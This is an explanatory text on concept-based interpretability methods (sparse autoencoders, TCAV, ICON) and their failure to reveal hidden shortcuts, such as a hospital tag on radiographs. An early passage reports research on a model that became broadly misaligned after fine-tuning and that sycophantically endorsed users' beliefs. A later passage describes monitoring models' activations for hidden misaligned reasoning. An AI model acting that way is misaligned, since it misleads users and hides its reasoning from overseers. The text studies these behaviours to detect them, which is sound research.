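$$u=\psi(a),\qquad a\approx\sum_i u_i d_i,\qquad \text{at most } K \text{ of the } u_i \text{ non-zero}$$

The vectors $d_i$ form the dictionary, and researchers call them latents or features. Because each activation uses only a few of them, the dictionary can be very large. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes one with two million latents for a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. ACE and CRAFT usually extract a few concepts from one class of images, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a single dictionary from a wide range of text.

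Computing two million exact effects would take two million extra runs of the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, approximate them all from one gradient. They ask how much less likely an answer would become if the activation $a$ had only an average amount of the latent's direction. With $g$ for the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to $a$, and $\bar a$ for the average activation, the estimate is

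$$\delta_i=-(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

This is gradient times input with a baseline, applied to concepts instead of pixels. If the gradient along a latent is −0.5 and the activation is 2 above average in that direction, $\delta_i$ is 1, so replacing the latent with its average would raise the loss by about 1. A latent with a gradient of −2 could affect the answer more, but it scores 0 if its activation is exactly average. The gradient alone shows which latents could produce an answer, while the attribution estimates which ones did. The estimate is linear, so it is poor where the model's response has saturated.

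They applied it to a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on false health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers to the same prompts, one misaligned and one not, and looked for the latents with the largest difference in attribution. They then steered a separate, well-behaved model by adding each latent's direction to its activations, and had GPT-5 grade the results. One latent increased misaligned answers by 53%, more than any other they tested. The same latent came first in a second case, where a model endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

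Choosing latents by attribution also found more latents that could steer a model than choosing those whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. This makes sense, since a latent can become more active without affecting the answer. Steering is a useful separate check because it changes the model's computation directly, but the effect of adding a large amount of a direction doesn't measure how much that direction contributed to the original answer.

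### Finding, naming and scoring

A concept attribution combines three separate results: a direction found in the model's activations, a name for that direction, and a score for its effect on an output.

| Method | Finding the direction | Naming it | Scoring its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Classifier trained on chosen examples | A person, before the search | Sign of the derivative |
| ACE | Clusters of image segments | A person, afterwards | TCAV score |
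| CRAFT | Matrix factorisation of image crops | A person, afterwards | Sobol index |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned dictionary | A person or a language model, afterwards | Attribution, often with steering as a check |

The latent that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found shows how uncertain the naming can be. GPT-5 described the texts that activated the latent most as long political arguments, and the answers the model wrote under steering as provocative and aggressive. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named the latent "provocative". Someone who had seen only the first set of texts might reasonably have called it "politics" and reported that politics makes the model misaligned, even though the direction and its measured effect would have been the same.

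Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. With TCAV, the engineer chooses the concept's name in advance, but she still needs to check that it fits. If her tagged images all come from one scanner and the untagged ones don't, the concept she labels "tag" may actually be the scanner. She can reduce this risk by pasting the tag onto copies of untagged radiographs and using the originals as the untagged set.

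### Concept bottleneck models

All of these methods look for concepts in a network that nobody trained to use them. A concept bottleneck model has them built in. It first predicts a list of human-defined concepts from the input, then computes its answer from those predictions alone:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=q(\hat c)$$

A bottleneck model for the hand radiographs might estimate the maturity of the finger joints, radius, ulna and wrist, then predict the age class from those four numbers. The engineer would not need to ask whether the second part uses the wrist estimate, because its only inputs are those four numbers. If $q$ is a weighted sum, the engineer can read off exactly how much each concept contributed.

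The developers have to choose the concepts before training, and usually need training images labelled with them. The guarantee also covers only $q$. The first part, $g$, is an ordinary network that could learn to score the wrist as immature whenever the image contains the "MGH" tag, because the tag occurs only on pre-puberty hands. The explanation would then list "immature wrist" without showing that the score came from the tag.

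A post hoc concept bottleneck model fits a new concept-based final stage to an existing network's activations, which avoids retraining everything. The result is a new predictor, so its explanations don't necessarily apply to the network the hospital already has. Madsen and colleagues train a language model with concepts built in, but in most work on language models, researchers still look for concepts after training.

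### Concepts in language models in 2026

TCAV works much the same way for language models, except that the output to explain is usually the probability of a token or an answer instead of a class score. Wenkmann and Garreau computed CAVs for text models from hand-picked sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. Researchers also add such vectors to a model's activations to steer its tone or honesty, so the same direction can be used to probe a model, explain its output or control it.

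Sparse autoencoders have a more modest role than many researchers once hoped. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models. This is a reason against using them when the concept is known and examples are available, because a probe is simpler. They are most useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the "provocative" latent.

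The large laboratories have shifted their goals accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to solving specific problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring models' activations for misaligned reasoning that doesn't appear in their written output. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In this method, one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions sometimes include false details.

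## When do concept scores mislead?

If the engineer tests the concept "tag" and gets a high score, the network may still not use the tag. The layer may contain information about the tag that the rest of the network ignores, or her tagged images may share some other property that the network does use. Another draw of comparison images might also have given a much lower score. And if every concept on her list scores low, the network may still rely on something she didn't list.

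### Readable but unused

Networks carry a lot of information that has no effect on their answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. Such a network cuts an image into patches, keeps a list of activations for each patch, and reads its answer from a separate summary list. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count from the patches containing objects with more than 90% accuracy, but overwriting those patches' activations with activations from another image didn't change the answer. The researchers tentatively suggest that the summary list no longer takes in information from the patches at that stage. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly but overwriting the activations changed the answer, so ranking the layers by probe accuracy would not have identified the ones where the patches affect the answer.

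A probe can also succeed by memorising. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check called the control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the probe on those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on them as on the real concept, its accuracy on the concept means little. The same paper describes a stronger test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find a concept's direction, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that such removals often leave the predictions unchanged.

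TCAV should avoid this problem because it uses the gradient of the class score, but the gradient is useful only if the concept activation vector (CAV) points in the direction that represents the concept.

### The best detector can be the wrong direction

Suppose a layer has two activations that share some noise $n$, and only the first responds to the tag $t$:

$$a_1=t+n,\qquad a_2=n$$

The best way to detect the tag is to compute $a_1-a_2$, which cancels the noise. A good classifier's CAV therefore points along (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) at length 1. If the class score is $-a_2$, the tag has no effect on it, because the tag has no effect on $a_2$. But the gradient of the score is (0, −1), and its dot product with the CAV is positive (0.71) for every image, so the tag still gets a TCAV score of 1.

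The second activation is a suppressor, like the uninformative measurement that had a large feature attribution score, but here it distorts the CAV. Subtracting the average untagged activations from the average tagged ones avoids this distortion. The difference points along (1, 0), and the derivative in that direction is correctly 0.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports the same kind of error in trained image networks. For the concept "wing", noise in a classifier's CAV gave the estimate of the network's overall sensitivity the wrong sign. Directions based on average activations matched the networks' true dependence on the concepts more closely.

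Sadeghi and Becker (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, 2026) built a series of directions in language models, from a noise-cancelling classifier to the plain difference of averages. They tested how well each direction detected truthfulness or sentiment, and how well adding it to the activations changed the model's behaviour. For a fair comparison, they gave every direction the same side effect on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favoured directions closer to the difference of averages than detection did. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives each concept two directions, one for finding it in an image and one for predicting how the output responds to it.

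The difference of averages is therefore the better default for the engineer, but it includes everything that differs on average between her two sets of images. If the tagged radiographs are also darker, it points partly towards "dark".

### Correlated concepts

In a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties appear almost only on men. Rane and colleagues describe work by Erogullari and colleagues in which the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction. Steering an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair. A classifier that used only beards would probably get a high score for neckties too.

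Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement. They also show that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the example images. If the tag is always in the top left corner, the engineer's CAV may mean "tag in the top left corner", and she could miss the network's response to tags elsewhere. Directions for the same concept in two layers also generally affect the output differently. The researchers recommend computing CAVs at several layers and checking how similar the CAVs of related concepts are.

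To measure the effect of correlation between concepts, Rane and colleagues trained 90 networks on small synthetic images and defined 100 concepts, 85 of which had no effect on the images. Some of these irrelevant concepts were correlated with concepts that did affect the images. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe gave to the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12. The probe tests only whether a concept can be predicted from the layer, which may be possible just because the layer encodes a correlated concept.

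Their own method, ICON, scores all the concepts together. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains:

1. Collect a few hundred images, each labelled with every concept on the list and with the correct class, which ICON treats as one more concept.
2. Find a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. The technique is partial least squares.
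3. Subtract what this pair explains and look for another, until a new pair adds less than 1%.
4. Within each pair, order the concepts by the size of their weights. Credit the first with all the variance it can explain, the next with whatever it adds, and so on.
5. Add up each concept's credit and divide by the layer's total variance.

The concepts' shares and the unexplained share $\sigma^2$ add up to 1:

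$$\sum_k\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)+\sigma^2=1$$

Suppose a layer has a single activation that equals "tag", and "scanner" has a correlation of 0.6 with "tag". A probe on this layer can explain 36% of the variance in "scanner". But ICON puts "tag" first, gives it all the credit, and gives "scanner" a score of 0.

In the simulation, ICON raised the irrelevant concepts' importance by a factor of at most 1.2 as the correlation grew. On average, it still assigned 34% of the total importance to the wrong concepts in one hidden layer and 22% in the next, compared with 52% and 39% for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON.

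### A microscope the model had never seen

Rane and colleagues then trained networks to classify photographs of skin lesions. They added an artificial microscope lens to some of the melanoma images, so that the lens became a shortcut. As they increased the share of melanoma images with the lens from 0 to 90%, the lens's share of ICON's explained importance at the output rose from about 0 to 43%.

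They also tested a network that had never seen the lens. They changed only the images used to examine it, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% every time. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation to as much as 12%, and two versions of TCAV consistently gave the lens high scores. In a similar test with an artificial timestamp, ICON again stayed below 1%. The usual TCAV score varied between 0.5% and 11% from one set of images to the next, and TCAV with the difference of averages stayed at about 9%.

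The probe's result is clearly an error, because it changed while the network stayed the same. The case against TCAV is a little weaker. Rane and colleagues assume that a network can't rely on something absent from its training data, but in the watermark study, a watermark lowered the performance of networks trained without watermarks. The lens may also have affected the clean skin network's outputs. Comparing those outputs on the same images with and without the lens would show how much of TCAV's score was false.

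ICON's low scores also depend partly on how it divides shared variance. Suppose an activation is the sum of "tag" and "scanner", which contribute equally and have a correlation of 0.6. ICON gives 80% of the credit to whichever comes first in its order and 20% to the other. This rule reduces false alarms, but it can miss a second shortcut that is correlated with a stronger one. If the tag appears on every pre-puberty hand in the engineer's test set and on no others, "tag" and "pre-puberty" are the same variable, and no statistical method can separate them. She would need radiographs of pre-puberty hands without the tag, or of older hands with it.

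An ICON share in a hidden layer isn't evidence that the network uses the concept either. In the simulation, concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the answer accounted for 72% to 84% of the true variance shares in one hidden layer, but only 1% or 2% at the output. In the skin networks, the lens showed up in early layers of both the clean network and the one with the shortcut, but it remained important up to the output only in the one with the shortcut. Rane and colleagues therefore advise following a concept through several layers.

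ICON was also applied to brain scans, where nobody knew the correct attribution in advance. One network identified binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. A network retrained on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated reached only 53%, which supports that attribution.

Another network estimated people's age. A probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age, while ICON gave every concept except age less than 1%. When Rane and colleagues chose test groups in which sex was no longer correlated with age, the network's errors hardly changed. They couldn't do the same for employment status, because some age groups had no retired people. But a statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the network's estimate after accounting for age and the other selected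 concepts.

### Unstable directions and unstable signs

A CAV depends on which example images someone happens to collect. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derive how much it varies when it is the difference between two averages. With $n_C$ concept images and $n_R$ comparison images, whose activations have covariances $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_R$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C}+\frac{\Sigma_R}{n_R}$$

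If the concept images and comparison images are equally spread out, using 30 of each gives a variance proportional to 1/30 + 1/30, or 0.067. Using 300 comparison images lowers this to 0.037, and using 3,000 lowers it only to 0.034. By then nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 30 concept images, so reducing it much further would require more concept images.

Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, for a fixed set of concept images and under mild conditions, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random comparison images. They found roughly this pattern for images, tables, text and combinations of images and text. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as $N$ grew, and one run could give a score of 0.7 and another 0.5.

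This instability arises because the TCAV score counts the signs of the derivatives and ignores their size. For the five zebras, with derivatives of 0.8, 0.3, 0.01, 0.02 and −0.5, flipping the signs of the two tiny values cut the score from 0.8 to 0.4. A more precise CAV doesn't help with an image whose true derivative is zero, because the estimated derivative is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

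In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues replace the count with a smooth score. For $m$ images with derivatives $S_i$,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

$\tau_i$ is the standard error of the derivative, or how much it typically varies between CAVs trained on different example images. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The number $\kappa$ sets how sharply it rises, and a very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary count. With $\kappa=1$, each term estimates the probability that the true derivative is positive.

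If the standard error is 0.1 for every zebra, the five terms are about 1, 1, 0.54, 0.58 and 0, so the smooth score is 0.62. The two sign flips lower it to 0.58, a drop of less than 0.05, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary score.

When random images are limited, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them into several modest sets and averaging the TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues recommend using them all for one CAV and smoothing the result, because smaller sets give noisier CAVs and pull the average towards 0.5. For example, if an image's derivative is two standard errors above zero when all the random images go into one CAV, its estimated sign is positive 98% of the time, compared with 81% for each CAV trained on one of five smaller sets. Averaging helps most for images whose derivatives are near zero, and smoothing can match the average of several runs without increasing the variance,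 at least if errors are normally distributed, as Schnoor and colleagues assume.

A test on photographs of birds used ten attributes, ten classes and 250 redraws of the example images per setting. The ordinary TCAV score varied most. Smoothing hardly changed which concepts ranked highest, so it matters less to someone who only wants to rank clearly different concepts.

Even with smoothing, the score doesn't measure importance. A derivative of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.001 still contributes almost exactly 1, because its sign is nearly certain. Measuring the size of the effect requires the derivatives themselves, which *CEBaB* (2022), a study of how concepts affect language models, used instead of the count.

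### The choice of comparison images

A CAV's direction depends as much on the images without the concept as on the images with it. In the earlier example, where striped images averaged (4, 5) and random images (1, 1), the derivative along "stripes" was 0.2. If the comparison set is instead photographs of plain-coated animals that average (4, 1), the CAV becomes (0, 1) and, with the same gradient of (1, −0.5), the derivative becomes −0.5. Only the comparison images changed, but stripes now appear to count against "zebra".

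Both results can be right, since one compares striped things with anything and the other compares them with plain animals. A reader who sees only the label "stripes" can't tell which comparison was made. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues call the usual choice of comparison data rather arbitrary, and show that in the worst case someone could manipulate a CAV to push TCAV scores towards a chosen result. Nicolson and colleagues found that, in a melanoma classifier, the choice of comparison images substantially changed what a CAV meant.

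The bird experiment illustrates why a large sample doesn't solve this. Some attributes are much more common in some species than in others, so a CAV for a wing pattern can partly represent the species. When Schnoor and colleagues compared birds with and without an attribute within each species, the share of images with a positive derivative sometimes changed considerably. Smoothing corrects for random error in a CAV's direction, but the direction may still partly represent the species.

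The engineer can avoid this for the tag by pasting it onto copies of her untagged images, so that everything else cancels when she subtracts the averages. She couldn't easily do the same for bone maturity, because pasting a more mature wrist onto a hand would change other things too.

### Missing and misnamed concepts

A concept list with only bones and joints can't reveal the tag's influence. If the tag makes the network more sensitive to a nearby joint, the engineer may even get a plausible anatomical explanation.

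ICON's unexplained share can partly warn that concept scores are misleading. For the age-estimating network, 30 concepts and age itself left about 22% of the variance in the output unexplained. In the skin networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer and 42% to 55% at the output. But the unexplained part can come from concepts missing from the list or from listed concepts that the network represents nonlinearly, and ICON can't distinguish the two or identify missing concepts. The small percentages for the microscope lens were shares of the explained part only.

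Methods that discover concepts avoid the need for a list, but someone then has to name what they find. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats each name as a hypothesis and notes that one description may fit several unrelated features. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes three ways to test such a hypothesis with the help of a language model:

- Write new texts from the description and check whether they activate the feature. A description that is too broad does badly.
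- Use the description to pick out activating texts from random ones. A description that is too narrow misses many.
- Strengthen and remove the feature while the model writes, and check whether the description matches the difference.

The texts that activated the "provocative" latent from the previous section suggested a different name from the texts it produced, which shows why the third test matters.

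A feature with a good description isn't necessarily important. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that automated scores measure how good the explanation is, and that searching through thousands of features produces false discoveries. If a researcher tests 32,768 features for a link with sentiment at the usual 5% level, about 1,600 will pass by chance even if none is related to sentiment.

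### Attribution against steering

Someone who has named the features may want to know which ones matter most. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP scores can identify them. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained classifiers to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, then computed SHAP scores for the classifiers.

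To measure actual effects, they strengthened 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table shows rank correlations between the scores and these effects, first ignoring signs and then including them:

| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |
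| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |

Only the two importance correlations for SHAP and the direction correlation for the weights were statistically significant. So SHAP weakly indicated which features mattered, but didn't reliably indicate whether strengthening a feature made GPT-2 more positive or more negative.

The failure on direction probably comes more from averaging than from SHAP. For a linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average in the test sentences and its average in the background sentences. Both sets came from the same collection, so that difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly due to chance. The weights alone don't have this problem. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared scores for individual sentences with the effect of removing features, the scores matched the direction of the effect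 better than averaged scores did, but the correlations were still only about 0.1.

SHAP also explained the classifiers, while the steering test measured GPT-2. A classifier may use a feature that GPT-2 ignores when it chooses the next word, so a decodable feature isn't necessarily one that GPT-2 uses. On the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient method agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but this doesn't show that any of them describes GPT-2.

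In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences and checked whether the scores identified the features whose activations had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, this happened 52% of the time, which is close to chance. They suspect that deleting a word spreads small changes over many features. All these results come from one small, old model, one layer and one task, so the exact correlations may not carry over to current models.

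### What would show that a network uses a concept?

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines a model as using a concept if setting the concept to different values changes the model's outputs. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, describes steps towards evidence of such use. In the engineer's case, she could first test whether a probe detects tags in ordinary test images. She could then add and erase tags and check that the probe's output changes to match, which rules out a probe that had learned some correlated property. Finally, she could shift the activations until the probe detects a tag in an untagged image, and see whether the class score changes.

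The last step shows that the network responds to this direction, but a real tag may move the activations along it much less than she did. She can check by pasting a tag onto a radiograph and recording the change in the pre-puberty score. Then she resets the activations along the tag direction to their untagged value without changing anything else. If the score returns to its old value, that direction carried the tag's effect. If it doesn't, the tag affects the score in some other way that the CAV doesn't capture.

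Nobody can edit age or sex in the input so cleanly. Rane and colleagues instead propose testing the network on people among whom the concept no longer predicts the answer, or retraining it on such data. Testing on new groups evaluates the network the hospital has. Retraining produces a different network, so a drop in accuracy shows how much predictive information the data contained besides the shortcut, and only indirectly what the original network had learned.

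## Can any of the three reveal an unknown shortcut?

An engineer who suspects the hospital tag can cover it, paste it onto other radiographs or test it as a concept. If she hasn't thought of the tag, she can't do any of this, and Adebayo describes two options she has left. She can list every shortcut she can think of and test the network for each, which works only if the right one is on her list. Or she can look at explanations of ordinary inputs and hope that a defective network's explanations look wrong.

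Researchers have often used explanations to expose shortcuts. In one famous example, LIME highlighted the snow behind a wolf. Yet in many user studies, people struggled to find model faults using these methods. Adebayo and colleagues explain this conflict by arguing that the successes mostly involved shortcuts that somebody already knew or suspected.

### Networks with a planted fault

They planted three kinds of shortcut: two they call visible (the hospital tag and a pair of vertical stripes) and one they call non-visible (a blurred background). Each shortcut accompanied a single class. Besides the hand radiographs, they used photographs of ten dog breeds and knee X-rays, which the network had to grade for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 4. They trained five networks for each condition, with different random seeds.

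To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, they computed a spurious score. Let $x$ be an image without the shortcut, $x^+$ the same image with the shortcut added, and $j$ the class it accompanied in training. With $\hat y$ for the network's answer, the score is

$$\mathrm{SC}=P\big(\hat y(x^+)=j\ \big|\ \hat y(x)\neq j\big)$$

If a network places 100 untagged hands in classes other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag switches 90 of them to pre-puberty, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 on one of the shortcuts, and normal if it scored below 0.1 on all of them. The experiment therefore compares two extremes. A real network might score 0.4, and its shortcut would presumably be harder to detect.

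They then compared explanations in four ways:

| Measure | Explanation | Compared with | A good method scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD (known signal) | Spurious network, image with the shortcut | An ideal explanation showing only the shortcut | High |
| CCM (cause for concern) | Spurious network, image without the shortcut | Normal network, same image | Low |
| FAM (false alarm) | Normal network, image with the shortcut | Spurious network, same image | Low |
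| FAM-GT (false alarm, ground truth) | Normal network, image with the shortcut | The same ideal explanation | Low |

CCM covers the case where an engineer doesn't know about the shortcut and sees only images without it. If both networks' explanations look alike on those images, she can't detect the shortcut from them.

Each family needs its own similarity measure. For heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Their rule of thumb was that 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. For concepts, they used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of scores could come from the same distribution. For training-point rankings, they applied the same test to the identical class metric. This metric is the fraction of the top-ranked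 training images that belong to the test image's true class.

### Heat maps with and without the tag

These are the results for the tag on hand radiographs:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

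When the image contained the tag and the network relied on it, the maps were fairly similar to an ideal map that shows only the tag. The maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, were also fairly similar to that ideal map. A bright tag is therefore evidence of a shortcut only to the extent that the values in the first row exceed those in the second. The difference is 0.09 for the gradient and about 0.2 for Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

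The difference almost vanished on the dog photographs, where the gradient maps of normal networks were slightly more similar to the tag-only map (0.76) than those of the networks that used the tag (0.71). An engineer who rejected every dog classifier with a bright tag on its heat map would have rejected the normal ones too. The 2026 watermark study found the same kind of false alarm with other methods and images.

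All four methods failed to detect the blur, even when it was in the image. K-SSD was between 0.13 and 0.21 for the hand task and did not exceed 0.35 in any task. This may be partly because blur is missing detail spread over a large area, so a map has no object to highlight.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from CCM that heat maps don't reveal an unknown tag. The Guided Backpropagation results support this directly. Its CCM was 0.64 to 0.75 across the three tasks, so its maps of untagged images looked much the same whether or not the network had the shortcut.

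For the other three methods, CCM was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. At face value, the spurious networks' maps differed from the normal networks' maps, as they should if the method is useful.

The difference may still be useless to the engineer. Two normal networks trained from different random seeds can also produce different maps, and we would need to know how similar those are before interpreting a value of 0.37. She also has no normal network to compare hers with, so she would have to recognise from the map alone that something was wrong. The negative conclusion is probably right for these methods, but her lack of a comparison network supports it better than the CCM values do.

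CCM also assumes that the images she inspects don't contain the shortcut, which is a stronger condition than her not knowing about it. If her test radiographs come from the same hospital as the training data, many will have the tag, and a bright patch on the letters "MGH" might give her the idea of testing for it.

The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a search of this kind. Radiologists used heat maps of lung images to judge whether a model relied on irrelevant features such as arrows, image borders and left-right markers. The researchers then generated altered images to show which features mattered.

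### Concept scores when the tag isn't on the list

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when Adebayo and colleagues included all three as concepts. When they compared only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal networks for any of the three shortcuts.

The test found no difference in the bone scores, but it could have missed a small shift. We would also expect this result, because TCAV tests each concept separately. A network can be sensitive to both the tag and the wrist, so the wrist's score doesn't have to fall when the tag's score is high.

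With another method, the scores of ordinary concepts did reflect a network's growing dependence on a shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at rates from 0% to 100% and checked whether these scores fell as the network came to depend on it. For the paper's own method, the correlation between the scores and a measure of the network's remaining reliance on ordinary concepts was 0.85 on photographs of celebrities and 0.82 on everyday scenes. Three versions of a post hoc concept bottleneck model didn't consistently track this reliance on both datasets.

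This is encouraging, but the trend appears only across a series of networks with different amounts of the shortcut. If the engineer's single network has a low score for "wrist", it may be using a shortcut, or it may be using bones that she didn't include. ICON's unexplained share is similarly ambiguous.

ACE should help here because it doesn't need a list of concepts. It first cuts images into segments and then builds concepts from them, so it can't find a shortcut that never gets its own segment. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether segmentation would isolate the shortcuts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. The 25% might be enough for ACE to find the tag if thousands of images have it, because ACE needs only a cluster of similar segments, but Adebayo and colleagues didn't test the later steps.

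They also found that TCAV raised fewer false alarms than heat maps, since it didn't indicate that normal networks relied on the shortcuts. But in a later test with an artificial microscope lens, TCAV gave high scores to a lens the network had never seen, which makes this finding less reassuring.

### Rankings that look better when the network is worse

To rank training points, Adebayo and colleagues trained a simple linear model to imitate each network and applied the influence formula to that model instead of the network itself. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. The rankings were similar to those from two other methods, one of which was TracIn, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76.

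When the test image contained the shortcut, the spurious networks' rankings had more shortcut images at the top, as hoped. But the identical class metric also rose, and a high value normally suggests that a network has learned sensible similarities.

Suppose a normal network's top ten for a pre-puberty hand contains seven pre-puberty hands and three slightly older ones with similar bones, so the metric is 0.7. For a network that relies on the tag, the top ten might all be tagged hands. Only pre-puberty hands have tags, so the metric would be 1. If the engineer chose between the two networks using this metric, she would choose the defective one.

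On images without the shortcut, the metric didn't differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. This is only weak evidence that the rankings were uninformative, because the metric depends only on the class of each training image. Two lists could contain entirely different radiographs and still both be 70% pre-puberty.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, because similarity measures can't establish what a person would notice. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant saw a dog breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") how likely they were to recommend the model for use, and gave a reason. The researchers randomly chose which participants to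 warn about possible spurious signals.

The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group with both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model, with a median below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who didn't know what to look for.

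The medians allow a slightly more favorable reading of SmoothGrad and TCAV, though not of influence functions, whose users didn't rate the spurious and normal models differently. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. With a warning, TCAV users again rated the spurious model one point lower, but both models' ratings fell by a point. The warning may mainly have made them more suspicious of both models, which was enough to push the spurious model below the midpoint. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and a median of 3 for a defective model would be a poor safeguard for a hospital.

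A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone found the shortcut. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that pilot participants called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of the 200 participants may likewise have noticed the shortcut and not objected to it.

Others may have ignored the explanations. In an earlier study, Adebayo asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a startup and use predictions and heat maps to judge dog classifiers with various faults. They relied mostly on whether the predictions were right. Judging this way favours a network that uses a shortcut, because its predictions are right as long as the shortcut is present.

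### What a classifier finds in the explanations

Either the explanations contain no trace of an unknown shortcut, or they contain one that people can't see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the person with a trained classifier:

1. Choose a shortcut and train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that don't.
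2. Take 70 networks of each kind, compute explanations for many images, and label each explanation by the kind of network it came from.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from a single explanation.
4. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, using new images.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the scale is the same for every family, so we can compare the families directly. We can't do this with Adebayo and colleagues' measures, because an SSIM value and the result of a statistical test have no common unit.

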